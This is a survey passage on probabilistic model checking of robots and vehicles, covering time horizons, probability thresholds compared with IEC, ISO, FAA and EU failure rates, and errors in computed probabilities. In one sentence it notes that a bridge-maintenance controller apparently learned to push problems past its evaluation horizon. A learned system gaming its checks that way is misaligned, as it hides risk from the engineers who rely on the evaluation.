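The horizons in these studies range from about a seventh of a second, for a cart that balances a pole, to 20 years, for three bridges. The table gives each study's main horizon, and a second one where a study has two. A horizon is part of the model if an event, clock or counter in the model ends the run.

| Study and system | Horizon | Where it sits | Length in seconds | What sets it |
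|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues: drone collecting objects | mission time limit | model | 900 or 500 | mission ends; no reason for the limits |
| Zhao and colleagues: drone inspecting turbines | one round of 36 turbines | model | about 282,000 on average | mission ends |
| Abeywickrama and colleagues: radiation robot | 4 moves; 5 steps in one query | model; formula | unknown | route ends; no reason for the 5 |
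| Gross: taxi with two jobs | end of the second job | formula, as an event | unknown | mission ends |
| Webster and colleagues: handover robot | time-out; limit on releasing the object | model; formula | 100; 2 | one handover; users consulted about the 2 |
| Han and colleagues: factory-hall robot | deadline for reacting | formula | 0.46 | one encounter; simulated collisions |
| Rafiq and colleagues: dressing robot | planned dressing time; none in other properties | formula; nowhere | unknown | one dressing |
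| Watson and colleagues: taxiing in light and dark | 20 steps per scenario | model | unknown | one scenario |
| Cleaveland and colleagues: emergency braking | until the car stops or gets too close | model | 2.25 if it never brakes | one encounter |
| Eiras and colleagues: driver assistance | end of a 500-metre road | model | 20 at the initial speed | one encounter |
| Proma and colleagues: warehouse vehicle | 9 steps | formula | unknown | round number (`F<10`); no reason |
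| Adam and colleagues: farm robot | ticks 1 to 19 | model clock, read by the formula | unknown | round number (20); no reason |
| Păsăreanu and colleagues: taxiing aircraft | 29 cycles; 3 for confidence intervals | model | unknown | round number (N = 30), no reason; computing limit for the 3 |
| Gross: blood platelets | 200 steps | formula | 8.6 million (100 days) | round number |
| Gross: bridge maintenance | 20 years | model | about 630 million | round number |
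| Spieker and colleagues: manufacturing plans | 20 tokens | model | not applicable | round number |
| Bacci and Parker, 2020: pendulum and cartpole | 7 steps | formula | about 0.35 and 0.14 | computing limit |
| Bacci and Parker, 2022: ball, cruise control, pendulum | 20, 7 and 6 steps | formula | under 0.84 for cruise control | computing limit |
| Cano Córdoba: car-park shield | k steps, value not given | formula | unknown | no reason |
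| Badings and colleagues: certificates | no limit | nowhere | unlimited | none needed |

Of the twenty main horizons, six cover a single task or encounter, six are round numbers, four last until the mission ends, and two are as long as the computation allowed. One of the other two is k, whose value is not stated, and the other belongs to the certificates, which have no time limit.

### Missions and encounters

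Ending the time horizon with the mission makes sense if the danger ends then too. Someone deciding whether to send out a drone can use the risk of one mission directly, but that figure doesn't show how quickly the risk builds up. Ireland and colleagues computed a probability of 0.018 to 0.041 that a rotor fails during a mission of two to four minutes. That risk may seem tolerable for a laboratory drone, but at the model's fault rate of 0.00018 per second, the probability of a fault during an hour of continuous flying is 1 − 0.99982^3600 ≈ 0.48.

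Mission time is also longer than time at risk. In one 170-second simulated run, the drone spent about 20 seconds recharging on the floor, where a rotor fault couldn't bring it down. A drone that recharges more often therefore has a lower risk per minute of mission, though its risk per minute of flight is the same. A low battery doesn't set the horizon in either drone study, because both drones recharge and carry on.

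An encounter is also a natural unit, provided that its outcome is settled by the time it ends. The braking car's encounter meets this condition because it ends with the car either stopped or too close. The driver-assistance model ends at the 500-metre mark whether or not the driver has passed the slower car, so a driver following dangerously closely at that point counts as safe. Converting the risk per encounter into an hourly risk also requires knowing how many encounters happen in an hour.

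A longer horizon makes a robot look better at its task but less safe. In the handover model, starting, moving, grasping and talking to the person take 26 of the robot's 100 seconds. That leaves 74 seconds for rereading its sensors, which is why the first version of the model gave a success probability of nearly 100%.

The derivation is documented only for the two deadlines, 0.46 and 2 seconds. A deadline for the robot's reaction doesn't help to decide over what period to count failures.

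### Computing limits and round numbers

Bacci and Parker (2020) report that they solved models of up to seven steps on a 4-core computer with 64 gigabytes of memory, and they list longer horizons as future work. They chose the horizon based on computing limits rather than how long a pendulum stays dangerous, so they could have used a longer one for the same pendulum on a bigger computer. Their result does not support any conclusion about what happens after the seventh step.

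PRISM could easily have handled a much longer horizon than the taxiing study's N = 30, so computing limits don't explain that choice. Only the calculation of confidence intervals reached a computing limit. Păsăreanu and colleagues mention a newer tool, fPMC, that addresses this problem, but they found it too immature to use on their models.

The warehouse vehicle is required to keep its distance from static objects "at all times", but the query covers nine steps. Proma and colleagues needed some limit because every situation in their Markov chain can eventually lead to failure. Without a horizon, the probability of failure would be 1 for all twelve starting situations, so the query couldn't distinguish between them.

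The choice of nine steps affects how much riskier one starting situation appears than another. In a single step, a vehicle near another robot is 7.6 times as likely to fail as one with nothing around it (0.076 against 0.01). Over nine steps it is only 2.2 times as likely (0.439 against 0.201), because a vehicle that starts with nothing around it has time to move into riskier situations. The one-step figures are more useful for finding out which situations are dangerous in themselves.

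### Harm that appears after the horizon

A bounded property can miss harm that occurs after the horizon, even when the trouble starts within it. In the taxiing model without the run-time check, calculations from the printed code give a probability of 0.026 that the plane has failed after three cycles, and 0.054 that it is in the outermost strip on the right and pointing outwards. The property counts a plane in this state as safe, but the plane has a 0.20 probability of failing in the next cycle.

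The handover model also stops too early. Webster and colleagues point out that the person may drop the object after the robot releases it, and the handover would still count as a success in the model. A dropped table leg could hurt someone a second after the period the property covers.

One remedy is to make the horizon long enough to include the outcome of any trouble that begins in the period of interest. Another is to label a state as a failure once harm is unavoidable. In the cruise-control task, the second remedy would have marked about a twelfth of the starting states as failures at step zero, even though their collisions happen after the seventh step.

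The farm-robot study avoids one form of the problem by counting exposure to the ultraviolet lamp as the injury, even if the person's eyes start to hurt hours later.

### Passing the same window again and again

A robot that survives one short window usually starts another. If each window has failure probability p and the windows are independent, the probability of at least one failure in n windows is

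1 − (1 − p)^n.

A robot that does ten-minute tasks around the clock completes 144 a day, or 52,560 a year:

| Failure probability per task | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | nearly 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.13 | nearly 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.014 | 0.995 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0014 | 0.41 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00014 | 0.051 |

To keep the daily risk to 0.01, the robot can fail in only about one task in 14,000.

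Treating a long run as a series of independent short windows can give the wrong failure probability if one window affects the next. In the taxiing model, the probability of failure within three cycles is 0.026. Treating 27 cycles as nine independent windows of three gives 1 − (1 − 0.026)^9 ≈ 0.21, but the model's probability over 27 cycles is about 0.44. The formula assumes that the plane starts each window centred and straight, whereas in the model it starts wherever the last window left it.

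Battery wear has the same effect over longer periods. The wind-farm drone recharges about 43 times per round and loses about 0.2% of its battery capacity each time. The first round's success probability doesn't apply to a second round, because the drone would start that round with about 8% less capacity.

Watson and colleagues deal with this in their proof that scenarios can safely follow one another. Let x be the vector of probabilities of the possible states at the start of a scenario, and let b be the vector of probabilities of failing from each of them. The scenario then fails with probability x·b. Let A be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each starting state to each end state without failing. If the plane survives, the state probabilities at the start of the next scenario are xA / (1 − x·b).

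They pick a limit ε and use an automatic solver to check whether every x with x·b ≤ ε leads to a next start that also meets the limit. If there are several types of scenario, such as bright and dark, the limit has to hold for all of them. If the check fails, they try a larger ε. Once it succeeds, the limit holds for every later scenario, so replacing p with ε in the formula above gives a valid upper bound.

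The formula can also misstate the risk when failures share a cause. Suppose a dirty lens gives every task a 0.1 probability of failing on one day in a hundred, and nothing fails on the other days. The average failure probability per task is 0.001, so the formula gives a daily risk of 0.13. The true chance of any failure on a given day is only about 0.01, but around 14 tasks fail on a day when the lens is dirty. Engineers who tested only on clean days would have estimated p as zero.

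A cruder formula, n × p, is safer because it doesn't assume the windows are independent. If p is the correct average over all the windows, the chance of at least one failure is at most n × p. For 144 tasks at 0.001 this gives 0.144, slightly above the 0.134 from the other formula. It doesn't help with the taxiing plane, because 0.026 is the risk of a first window and later windows are riskier.

### Steps without a duration

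Calculating an hourly risk also requires knowing how long each step takes. At the taxiing model's settled risk of about 2.3% per cycle, the plane lasts a little over 40 cycles on average. That would be about 4 seconds if a cycle took a tenth of a second, and more than 40 seconds if it took a full second.

A fixed number of steps can contain a varying number of actions. In the 2020 pendulum study, each step has a 0.2 probability of a fault that makes the action happen twice, so seven steps contain 8.4 actions on average and as many as 14.

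Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that safety engineers more often use continuous-time Markov chains when they want the rate of failure over a given period. These models have clock time built in. They also allow requirements that need no time horizon, such as a mean time to failure of at least 200 hours. If the failure rate is constant, this means a risk of at most about 0.005 per hour.

### Reading the failure curve

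Choosing a horizon is much easier if a study reports the failure probability for every horizon up to some maximum. When the horizon is part of the formula, this takes almost no extra work, because each pass of the calculation already gives the probability for a horizon one step longer.

For the taxiing plane without the run-time check, part of the curve looks like this:

| Cycles | Probability of having failed | Risk in the latest cycle, if still going |
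|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 0.026 | 1.7% |
| 5 | 0.075 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.175 | 2.3% |
| 20 | 0.34 | 2.3% |
| 29 | 0.46 | 2.3% |

The plane can't fail in the first cycle because it starts centred and straight, so a one-cycle horizon would have given a failure probability of zero. The risk per cycle then climbs and levels off. After that, the risk per cycle describes the system better than the total at cycle 29, which is just where the calculation stopped.

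If the curve of failure probability flattens below 1, the remaining runs have mostly reached states from which they can no longer fail, such as landed or switched off. The height of the plateau is then the risk of the whole mission, and any horizon on the plateau gives nearly the same result. If the risk per step keeps growing, perhaps from wear, any short horizon will underestimate the risk in later use.

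Hoffmann and colleagues plot the probability that a drone succeeds by a deadline, for a range of deadlines. The probability starts to rise only after some time, because the drone has to search part of the arena before it can have found every object. With a deadline earlier than that, even a good drone would have almost no chance of success.

How two designs compare can also depend on the time horizon. The run-time check on TaxiNet cuts the failure probability by more than half over three cycles but by only about two-fifths over 29, so its relative benefit shrinks as the plane taxis for longer. Reporting results at three or four horizons, such as one manoeuvre, one mission and one day, would usually be enough to show this.

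### Short horizons or whole missions?

The main arguments for a short horizon are that model errors build up as the horizon gets longer, and that many controllers replan repeatedly. For example, the simulated car in *Safe Control under Uncertainty* (Sadigh and Kapoor, 2015) plans a right turn by looking ahead 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, or 2 seconds in total. It carries out only the first step, updates its estimates from new sensor readings, and plans again.

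They also tested the method on a simulated drone, with a look-ahead of 20 steps of 0.03 seconds. The drone had misjudged the position of a ceiling, and its first plan went through it. Later readings corrected the estimate, and the drone reached its goal safely. An evaluation that assumed the drone would follow its first plan to the end would have predicted a collision that replanning prevented.

But replanning can come too late. Sadigh and Kapoor describe their method as optimistic because it assumes that the safety property holds at every moment beyond the look-ahead. A car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed v covers 2v metres in 2 seconds and needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, where a is its braking deceleration. If the obstacle appears in the plan only when it is 2 seconds away, the car can stop in time only if v is at most 4a. That limit is 28 metres per second if the car can brake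 at 7 metres per second squared, and 16 metres per second on a slippery road where it can brake at only 4 metres per second squared. The calculation assumes that planning takes no time, but the plans in the study took up to 2 seconds each to compute on a laptop.

The argument for checking whole missions is that people near the machine are at risk throughout the mission. A designer can make the failure probability within a window as small as they like by shortening the window, and a controller trained against a fixed horizon may learn to delay problems until after it, as the bridge-maintenance network seems to have done. Checking whole missions also allows a fair comparison between a slow, cautious policy and a fast one, because the cautious policy's extra time counts against it.

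Replanning does not by itself require a short horizon. The planner may look only 2 seconds ahead, but an analyst can include it in the model and compute the risk of the whole drive, including every change of plan. Model error is a stronger reason for a short horizon. If it forces the analyst to use one, the result should include a condition on the state in which each window ends, as in the proof for repeated taxiing scenarios. Otherwise the result covers only the first window.

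## How were the probability thresholds chosen?

Most of these studies never set a threshold. This section adds four studies to the twenty in the table of horizons. *QANAD* (2024) models robots that have 10 minutes to deliver medicine to a hospital room. *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* (Morse, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2016) and *A Fuzzy Approach to Qualification in Design Exploration for Autonomous Robots* (Morse, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2017), both from Bristol, compare designs for a robot that assists a person at home. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write plans for a simulated robot and checks the plans with PRISM.

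| What the study does about a threshold | Studies |
|---|---|
| Queries a probability and sets no threshold | 11 |
| Mentions a threshold but gives no value for it, or never checks it | 6 |
| Sets only thresholds of 0 or 1 | 2 |
| Sets a threshold between 0 and 1 | 5 |

The six in the second row include Eiras and colleagues, who used their threshold of 0.001 only to explain the notation, and Proma and colleagues, who appeal to safety integrity level 2 without turning it into a number. Watson and colleagues are among the eleven because they computed their limit ε from what the taxiing plane could achieve, not from what anyone would accept.

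These are the five studies in the last row:

| Study | Threshold | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Webster and colleagues | handover succeeds: at least 0.95, or at least 0.6 | their own estimates of acceptable productivity |
| Rafiq and colleagues | robot aborts: below 0.1; finishes: above 0.9; finishes in time: above 0.95 | none given |
| Badings and colleagues | system reaches its goal safely: up to 0.999999 | apparently test values |
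| Morse and colleagues, 2017 | robot reaches the person: at least 0.9 | example |
| Arya and colleagues | robot reaches each goal: at least 0.8; avoids an obstacle: at least 0.7 | an earlier paper |

As far as the papers show, none of these numbers comes from a standard, a client or an outside expert. Webster and colleagues came closest by reasoning that a factory robot must succeed often enough to keep up with production and avoid costly damage, but they estimated the rate themselves.

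Outside sources did supply other limits, such as the taxiing study's 8 metres from the centre line and the turbine drone's 30% battery reserve. These limits define an unsafe outcome or help to avoid one. Deciding how often such an outcome is acceptable is harder, and the researchers mostly had no outside source for that.

### Example values

An older example comes from teaching slides by Parker (2015), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Strategy Synthesis for Robot Navigation*. In PRISM's notation, it is roughly:

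`"trigger" => P>=0.999 [ F<=20 "deploy" ]`

In one example from the slides, an airbag must deploy within 20 one-millisecond steps of being triggered, with probability at least 0.999. The slides give no source for 0.999, but a teaching example doesn't need one. In another example, a robot on a grid can reach a goal with probability at most 0.5. The thresholds are 0.4 and 0.6, presumably because one is below 0.5 and the other is above it.

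The thresholds in Arya and colleagues' study are example values too, but its main results depend on them. Their robot must visit three goals in order on a grid while an obstacle patrols part of it. Each move works with probability 0.7 and otherwise slips to one side. A language model writes an ordered list of rules for choosing moves, and PRISM checks the list on each new map before the robot may use it. The requirements are:

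- to reach each goal with probability at least 0.8
- to avoid entering a goal before the earlier ones with probability at least 0.8
- to avoid the moving obstacle on the way to each goal with probability at least 0.7.

The formulas contain no time limit. Their probability thresholds come from an earlier paper by three of the same authors. The thresholds allow the robot a higher probability of hitting the obstacle (0.3) than of missing a goal (0.2), which would be a strange choice for a real robot.

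The 0.7 also applies to each leg of the trip separately. Suppose a robot only just meets it on all three legs, and the legs are independent. It then completes the trip without a collision with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, so it hits the obstacle on about two trips in three and still passes. (A collision doesn't appear to end the trip in this model.)

On average, the rule lists that Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote met every requirement on 91% of the random test maps, compared with 77% for the best competing method. The paper acknowledges that different thresholds would have given different percentages. In its worked example, a rule list visits the second goal before the third with probability 0.793, which is below the threshold of 0.8, so the software generates a new list, which achieves 0.822. The shortfall of 0.007 therefore triggers a step that typically takes about 13 minutes, whereas checking an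 old list takes about 3 seconds.

For two other test problems, Arya and colleagues based the threshold on the best achievable result. In a version of Pac-Man, the probability that the ghosts catch the player must be at most 0.56, which is 0.009 above the lowest possible probability in a game of length 50. In the Mars rover problem, the controller acts as an adversary to the rover's scheduling software and must make it fail with at least 95% of the highest possible probability. They describe the rover's thresholds as stand-ins for ones that stakeholders would set.

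A threshold near the optimum is useful for comparing methods because it shows which controllers are nearly as good as possible, but it is a poor guide to acceptable risk. A 56% chance of being caught meets the threshold because no controller could do much better. If the lowest achievable chance were 90%, the threshold would be a little above 90%.

### What regulators and standards ask for

Safety standards and regulators publish thresholds, mostly as rates per hour. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 62061 applies its approach to machinery. Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a summary by a maker of safety equipment, gives hourly failure rates for three safety integrity levels (SILs). IEC 61508 uses the same ranges and adds a fourth, stricter level. Each rate applies to one safety function, such as stopping a robot arm when someone opens a gate, and covers only random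 hardware failures. The rates therefore exclude cases where a neural network misreads a clear picture from a working camera.

IEC 61508 rates safety functions that a machine rarely needs on another scale, based on how much they reduce the risk. Adam and colleagues seem to have used this scale when they matched their farm robot's detector to levels 1 and 2. But a hundredfold reduction from a risk of just over 0.1 still leaves a risk of about 0.001, and whether that is acceptable depends on how often the robot runs the risk.

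ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. At its strictest level, ASIL D, random hardware failures should violate a given safety goal less than once in 10^8 hours. One such goal is that the car must not brake hard for no reason.

For airliners, the threshold depends on how bad the failure is. According to the US aviation regulator's guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a failure that could injure people should have an average probability per flight hour on the order of 10^-5 or less. The figure is 10^-7 for serious or fatal injuries to a few people and 10^-9 for a catastrophe (two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane). A calculated probability of up to 3 × 10^-9 can still count as "on the order of" 10^-9.

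Unlike nearly all the thresholds in the robot studies, the 10^-9 threshold has a known derivation. In the usual account, airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. That suggested a limit of 10^-7 per hour for all system failures together. Regulators then assumed, more or less arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each one an equal share of the limit, or 10^-9 per hour.

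Besides using this number, the FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe. It generally considers a purely quantitative analysis insufficient because the inputs are so uncertain. For some evacuation equipment, it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead of a probability, because too many factors affect an evacuation for anyone to calculate one.

A footnote in the European Commission's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems gives an indicative limit of 10^-7 fatalities per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use a different measure if they show that it leads to no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport. At this rate, a fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drove 10 hours a day would cause about one death every 2.7 years.

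| Source | Figure | Unit | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62061, SIL 1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | dangerous failures per hour | one safety function, random hardware failures |
| IEC 62061, SIL 2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | same | same |
| IEC 62061, SIL 3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | same | same |
| IEC 61508, SIL 4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | same | same |
| ISO 26262, ASIL D | below 10^-8 | violations per hour | one safety goal, random hardware failures |
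| FAA, catastrophic | about 10^-9 or less | average probability per flight hour | one failure condition |
| European Commission | 10^-7 (indicative) | fatalities per hour of operation | all causes together |

The same number can mean different things in different rows. The European criterion limits deaths, so converting it to a collision threshold requires an estimate of the fraction of collisions that are fatal. If one collision in 1,000 kills someone, a limit of 10^-7 deaths per hour allows 10^-4 collisions per hour. The criterion is also a total, so deaths from hardware faults, misread images and bad decisions must together stay within it.

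### From an hourly rate to a mission threshold

As with the drone's rotor faults, a mission of T hours with a small hourly failure rate r has a failure probability of about r × T. Aviation uses the same relation in reverse, dividing the average probability per flight by the average flight length to get the average probability per flight hour (MathPages, *Probability for Regulatory Requirements*).

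Take the loosest rate that still counts as SIL 2, 10^-6 per hour. The Glasgow drone's longest expected mission with two objects lasts 223.7 seconds, or 0.0621 hours, so the threshold for one mission would be

10^-6 × 0.0621 ≈ 6.2 × 10^-8.

PRISM's highest probability for a rotor fault on this mission was 0.041, about 660,000 times the threshold. Here is the same calculation for two more missions:

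| Mission | Failure | Length | Threshold at 10^-6 per hour | Reported probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone collecting two objects | rotor fault | 224 seconds | 6.2 × 10^-8 | 0.041 | 660,000 |
| Drone inspecting turbines, 25% reserve | empty battery | 65 hours | 6.5 × 10^-5 | 0.09 | 1,400 |
| Robot handing over an object | failed handover | up to 100 seconds | 2.8 × 10^-8 | 0.12 | 4.3 million |

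Dividing the hourly rate by the number of encounters in an hour gives the threshold for each encounter. The length of an encounter can't be used instead, because Eiras and colleagues' driver takes about 20 seconds to deal with a slower car but doesn't meet one every 20 seconds. If there are six encounters an hour, the threshold for each is about 1.7 × 10^-7, and the assisted driver's crash probability of 0.242 is about 1.5 million times higher.

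Parker's airbag threshold is also stricter than it looks because it counts failures per trigger rather than per hour of driving. If a car needs its airbag once in 100,000 hours, an airbag that fails once in 1,000 triggers will fail when needed once in 10^8 hours, which is comparable to the strictest figures for road vehicles.

Hourly averages can also hide differences between missions. A target of 10^-9 per flight hour allows a failure that can happen only during landing to occur once in 10^8 landings if flights last ten hours, but only once in 10^9 landings if they last one hour. At these rates both aeroplanes meet the target, but passengers on the longer flight face ten times the risk on landing.

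### Do the gaps mean that the robots are unsafe?

Ratios ranging from 1,400 to 4.3 million don't show that the robots are dangerous, because some of the inputs are invented. For example, the fault rate assumed for the Glasgow drone means a rotor fault about every 100 minutes of flying, and a real drone that unreliable would hardly be worth using. If the true rate were 1,000 times lower, the ratio would be about 1,000 times smaller.

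In other cases, failure means that the robot does not complete its mission. The handover robot has the largest ratio in the table, but in most of its failed handovers it just kept hold of the object. That is an inconvenience, and it makes little sense to compare its rate with a rate of dangerous failures.

The models also leave out other safeguards. A pilot could stop a taxiing aeroplane, and a warehouse vehicle might have a bumper that cuts the power. Suppose such a bumper failed to prevent harm one time in 10,000, independently of the vehicle's other faults. The warehouse vehicle's highest failure probability, 0.439 over nine steps, would then fall to about 0.00004. Engineers often assign the integrity level to a simple protective device such as a bumper, because they can't show that a complicated controller meets it.

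None of this shows that the robots are safe. The standards' hardware failure rates don't cover misread images or bad decisions, which are the main source of risk in several of these models. A robot whose hardware all meets SIL 2 could still misjudge a third of what it sees. Demonstrating a failure probability of 10^-8 would also take far more evidence than any of these studies has.

### Why leave the threshold out?

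A query that returns a probability is often more useful to a designer than a pass or fail. Morse and colleagues varied their home-care robot's speed limit, the time allowed to reach the person and the battery level at which the robot recharges. PRISM computed the highest achievable probability of reaching the person for each of the 540 resulting designs. Their 2017 paper marks the strictest designs that reach 0.9. A designer who wants 0.95 can apply that threshold to the same results.

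The 2016 version leaves the threshold as a symbol, ρ. With enough battery charge, three designs gave similar results: a speed limit of 4 with 4 time cycles to reach the person, a limit of 3 with 5 cycles, and a limit of 2 with 6. Morse and colleagues preferred the slowest because it is safest around people. If they had learned only that all three designs passed, they could not have seen how much the slower speed reduces the chance of success.

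Numerical results can also reveal mistakes. Webster and colleagues used the success rate to compare their three methods partly because true-or-false results can hide differences between models. Their first PRISM model and their first simulation would both have passed the 60% threshold, so there would have been no reason to look for the missing grip failures.

There is also a good argument for leaving the choice of threshold to someone else, because researchers who model a warehouse have no special right to decide how much risk its workers should face. If they publish the probability, the operator, the workers or a regulator can compare it with their own threshold.

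Without a threshold, no result can fail the check. The taxiing study could count its run-time check as a success because the check lowered the failure probability, and the driver-assistance study could do the same with a system that still left a crash probability of 0.242. *QANAD* includes a query for the probability that urgent medicine fails to arrive within 10 minutes, but doesn't specify how high that probability would have to be before the hospital should send a nurse. If people choose a threshold after seeing the result, it's tempting to choose one that the system meets.

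Arya and colleagues' thresholds are arbitrary, but by default the software doesn't start a run if no rule list passes them. In a test with 36 Pac-Man games, it didn't start 13. The paper also reports the computed probabilities for Pac-Man, so readers can apply a threshold other than 0.56. Any of the eleven studies that only query a probability could also have set a threshold before running PRISM, with almost no extra work.

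## How far can the computed probabilities be trusted?

A computed failure probability can be wrong because the tool miscalculates, because the model has the wrong transition probabilities, or because the model omits a state or a kind of harm. Tool developers have made good progress on the first problem. The other two usually cause much larger errors, and a model checker can't detect them because it works only from the model.

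### Errors in the arithmetic

Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. In *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Hartmanns (2021) tested PRISM, Storm and mcsta on a five-state Markov chain in which the probability of reaching a target is 0.5 + 10^-18. All three tools wrongly reported, in at least some settings, that this probability was at most 0.5. PRISM and Storm gave the correct result when they calculated with exact fractions, which is practical only for small models.

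An error of 10^-18 hardly matters for a robot. Each rounding changes a number by at most about one part in 10^16, and the recursion for a bounded property only adds and multiplies nonnegative numbers, so subtraction can't magnify the errors. A 200-step query with ten operations per state in each pass would be off by a few parts in 10^13. Ordinary programming bugs can cause much larger errors, and so can stopping the iteration too early when a property has no horizon.

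In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) deal with such errors by having Storm produce a certificate that a separate, much simpler program can check. To certify an upper bound in a Markov chain, Storm assigns each state a number, and the checker confirms that no state's number is smaller than the weighted average of its successors' numbers.

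Suppose the cleaning robot on the landing can now dock safely. From the clear state it docks with probability 0.1, moves to the edge with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays clear. The edge works as before. Take 0.21 for clear, 0.41 for the edge, 0 for docked and 1 for fallen:

- Clear: 0.8 × 0.21 + 0.1 × 0.41 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.209, which is below 0.21.
- Edge: 0.6 × 0.21 + 0.2 × 0.41 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.408, which is below 0.41.

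So 0.21 is a valid upper bound on the probability that the robot ever falls, no matter how the tool computed it. The exact probability is 0.2. Chatterjee and colleagues also used a proof assistant to prove their checker correct. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) applies the same kind of proof to the solution method itself, including its rounding, and the resulting code now runs inside mcsta.

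### Errors that grow with the horizon

Suppose each row of transition probabilities is off by at most e in total variation, so the model's probability of moving to any set of next states differs from the true one by at most e. For example, if the robot at the edge falls with probability 0.25 instead of the model's 0.2, and returns to the clear with probability 0.55 instead of 0.6, that row is off by 0.05.

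Now imagine running the model and the real robot side by side, with their random outcomes matched as closely as possible. They part ways at each step with probability at most e, so they stay together for all k steps with probability at least (1 − e)^k. Their failure probabilities can therefore differ by at most

1 − (1 − e)^k ≤ k × e.

*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves this for a broader class of approximations and shows that the limit can't be improved. The worst case is a machine that never fails in the model but actually fails with probability e at every step.

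With k = 100 and e = 0.0001, the error can be as large as 0.01. That is 10,000 times a threshold of one in a million, so the tool could return a failure probability of zero for a machine whose true failure probability is far above the threshold. To keep the error below the threshold, e would have to be below 10^-8. Measuring a probability near one half to within even 0.0001 takes about 100 million observations.

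The limit is lower if runs tend to end early. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) replaces k with the expected number of steps before the run ends. If a mission lasts 12 steps on average, the error is at most 12 × e, even with a horizon of 1,000 steps.

Percentage errors in transition probabilities do less harm when the failure probability is small. The probability of a path is the product of its transition probabilities, so if no true transition probability is more than 1% above its value in the model, the true failure probability over 100 steps is at most 1.01^100 ≈ 2.7 times the computed one. If the computed probability is one in a million, the true one is then at most 2.7 in a million, so the result is still useful. But estimating a rare event's probability to within 1% requires observing it about 38,000 times, which is not feasible for a catastrophe. And if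 the model assigns zero probability to a transition that can occur, no percentage bound covers the error.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

One response is to give each transition a range of probabilities and compute the worst case, as Cleaveland and colleagues did for emergency braking. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) adds a check on whether the ranges still apply in a new environment.

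In one test by Peper and colleagues, a simulated agent had to reach a waypoint within 100 steps without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. PRISM computed a success probability between 0.58 and 1, and the agent succeeded every time in the original environment. The researchers then shifted the estimates by 2.45 to 3 units. The success rate fell to 0.505 with the smallest shift and 0.025 with the largest, both below PRISM's lower bound.

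The check detected this. It uses fresh data to estimate how likely the true probabilities are to lie within the ranges. The estimate was 0 in all ten shifted environments and 0.65 to 0.78 in the original one. But these shifts were large, and the team left out smaller ones because it couldn't clearly classify them. The estimate is also a median over all the states, so it could stay high even if the ranges were wrong in the few states that matter most.

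Separate probability ranges for every transition can be wider than necessary. If a gripper slips with the same probability in 50 different states, pooling equal amounts of data from all 50 makes the margin of error about seven times smaller, and the worst-case calculation no longer allows a different slip rate in each state. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, build such shared quantities into the model and report substantially tighter results.

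If a transition's probability range includes zero, the transition may not exist. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that complicated properties, such as visiting two places over and over forever, then need a different verification method. A simple property with a step limit avoids this difficulty because the tool can pick the worst value in each range at every pass.

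### An underwater vehicle and a catastrophe nobody has seen

In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) use one method to estimate the probabilities of common events and another for catastrophes that have never happened. Their example is an underwater vehicle that has to find a valve panel and turn the valves.

The model is a Markov chain with three layers. The top layer contains normal operation, such as searching for the panel. From there the vehicle can enter an unsafe state in the middle layer, such as poor visibility in muddy water, and then either recover or move to the bottom layer, which contains the failures. Zhao and colleagues suggest taking the top layer from the vehicle's planning software and the other two from standard hazard analysis. Their simplified example has six states.

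The main properties are `P=? [ true U (s=3) ]` for completing the mission and `P=? [ true U (s=6) ]` for a catastrophic failure. Both are queries with no required probability or time limit, so the horizon is the end of the mission. The team checks them before the mission. During the mission, the vehicle rechecks them from its current state with updated probabilities, so that it could abort if the risk became too high. Like the dressing robot, it uses formulas computed in advance.

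For common events, the vehicle combines a prior guess with the observed frequency. Because experts may disagree about the guess, both the guess and its weight are ranges. In 1,566 steps of searching at one speed, the vehicle moved on to the next stage 85 times. The guess was between 0.01 and 0.1, and it counted as much as 100 to 300 observations. The lowest and highest estimates are

(300 × 0.01 + 85) / (300 + 1,566) ≈ 0.047 and (300 × 0.1 + 85) / (300 + 1,566) ≈ 0.062.

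If the observed frequency falls outside the guessed range, the gap between the estimates can widen. Zhao and colleagues propose using this widening as a warning. Suppose the sensors don't detect muddy water, so the vehicle keeps searching as if the water were clear. It would stay in the search state far too long, and several estimates would conflict with their guesses at once. This could reveal a problem the vehicle can't detect directly, but Zhao and colleagues don't test it.

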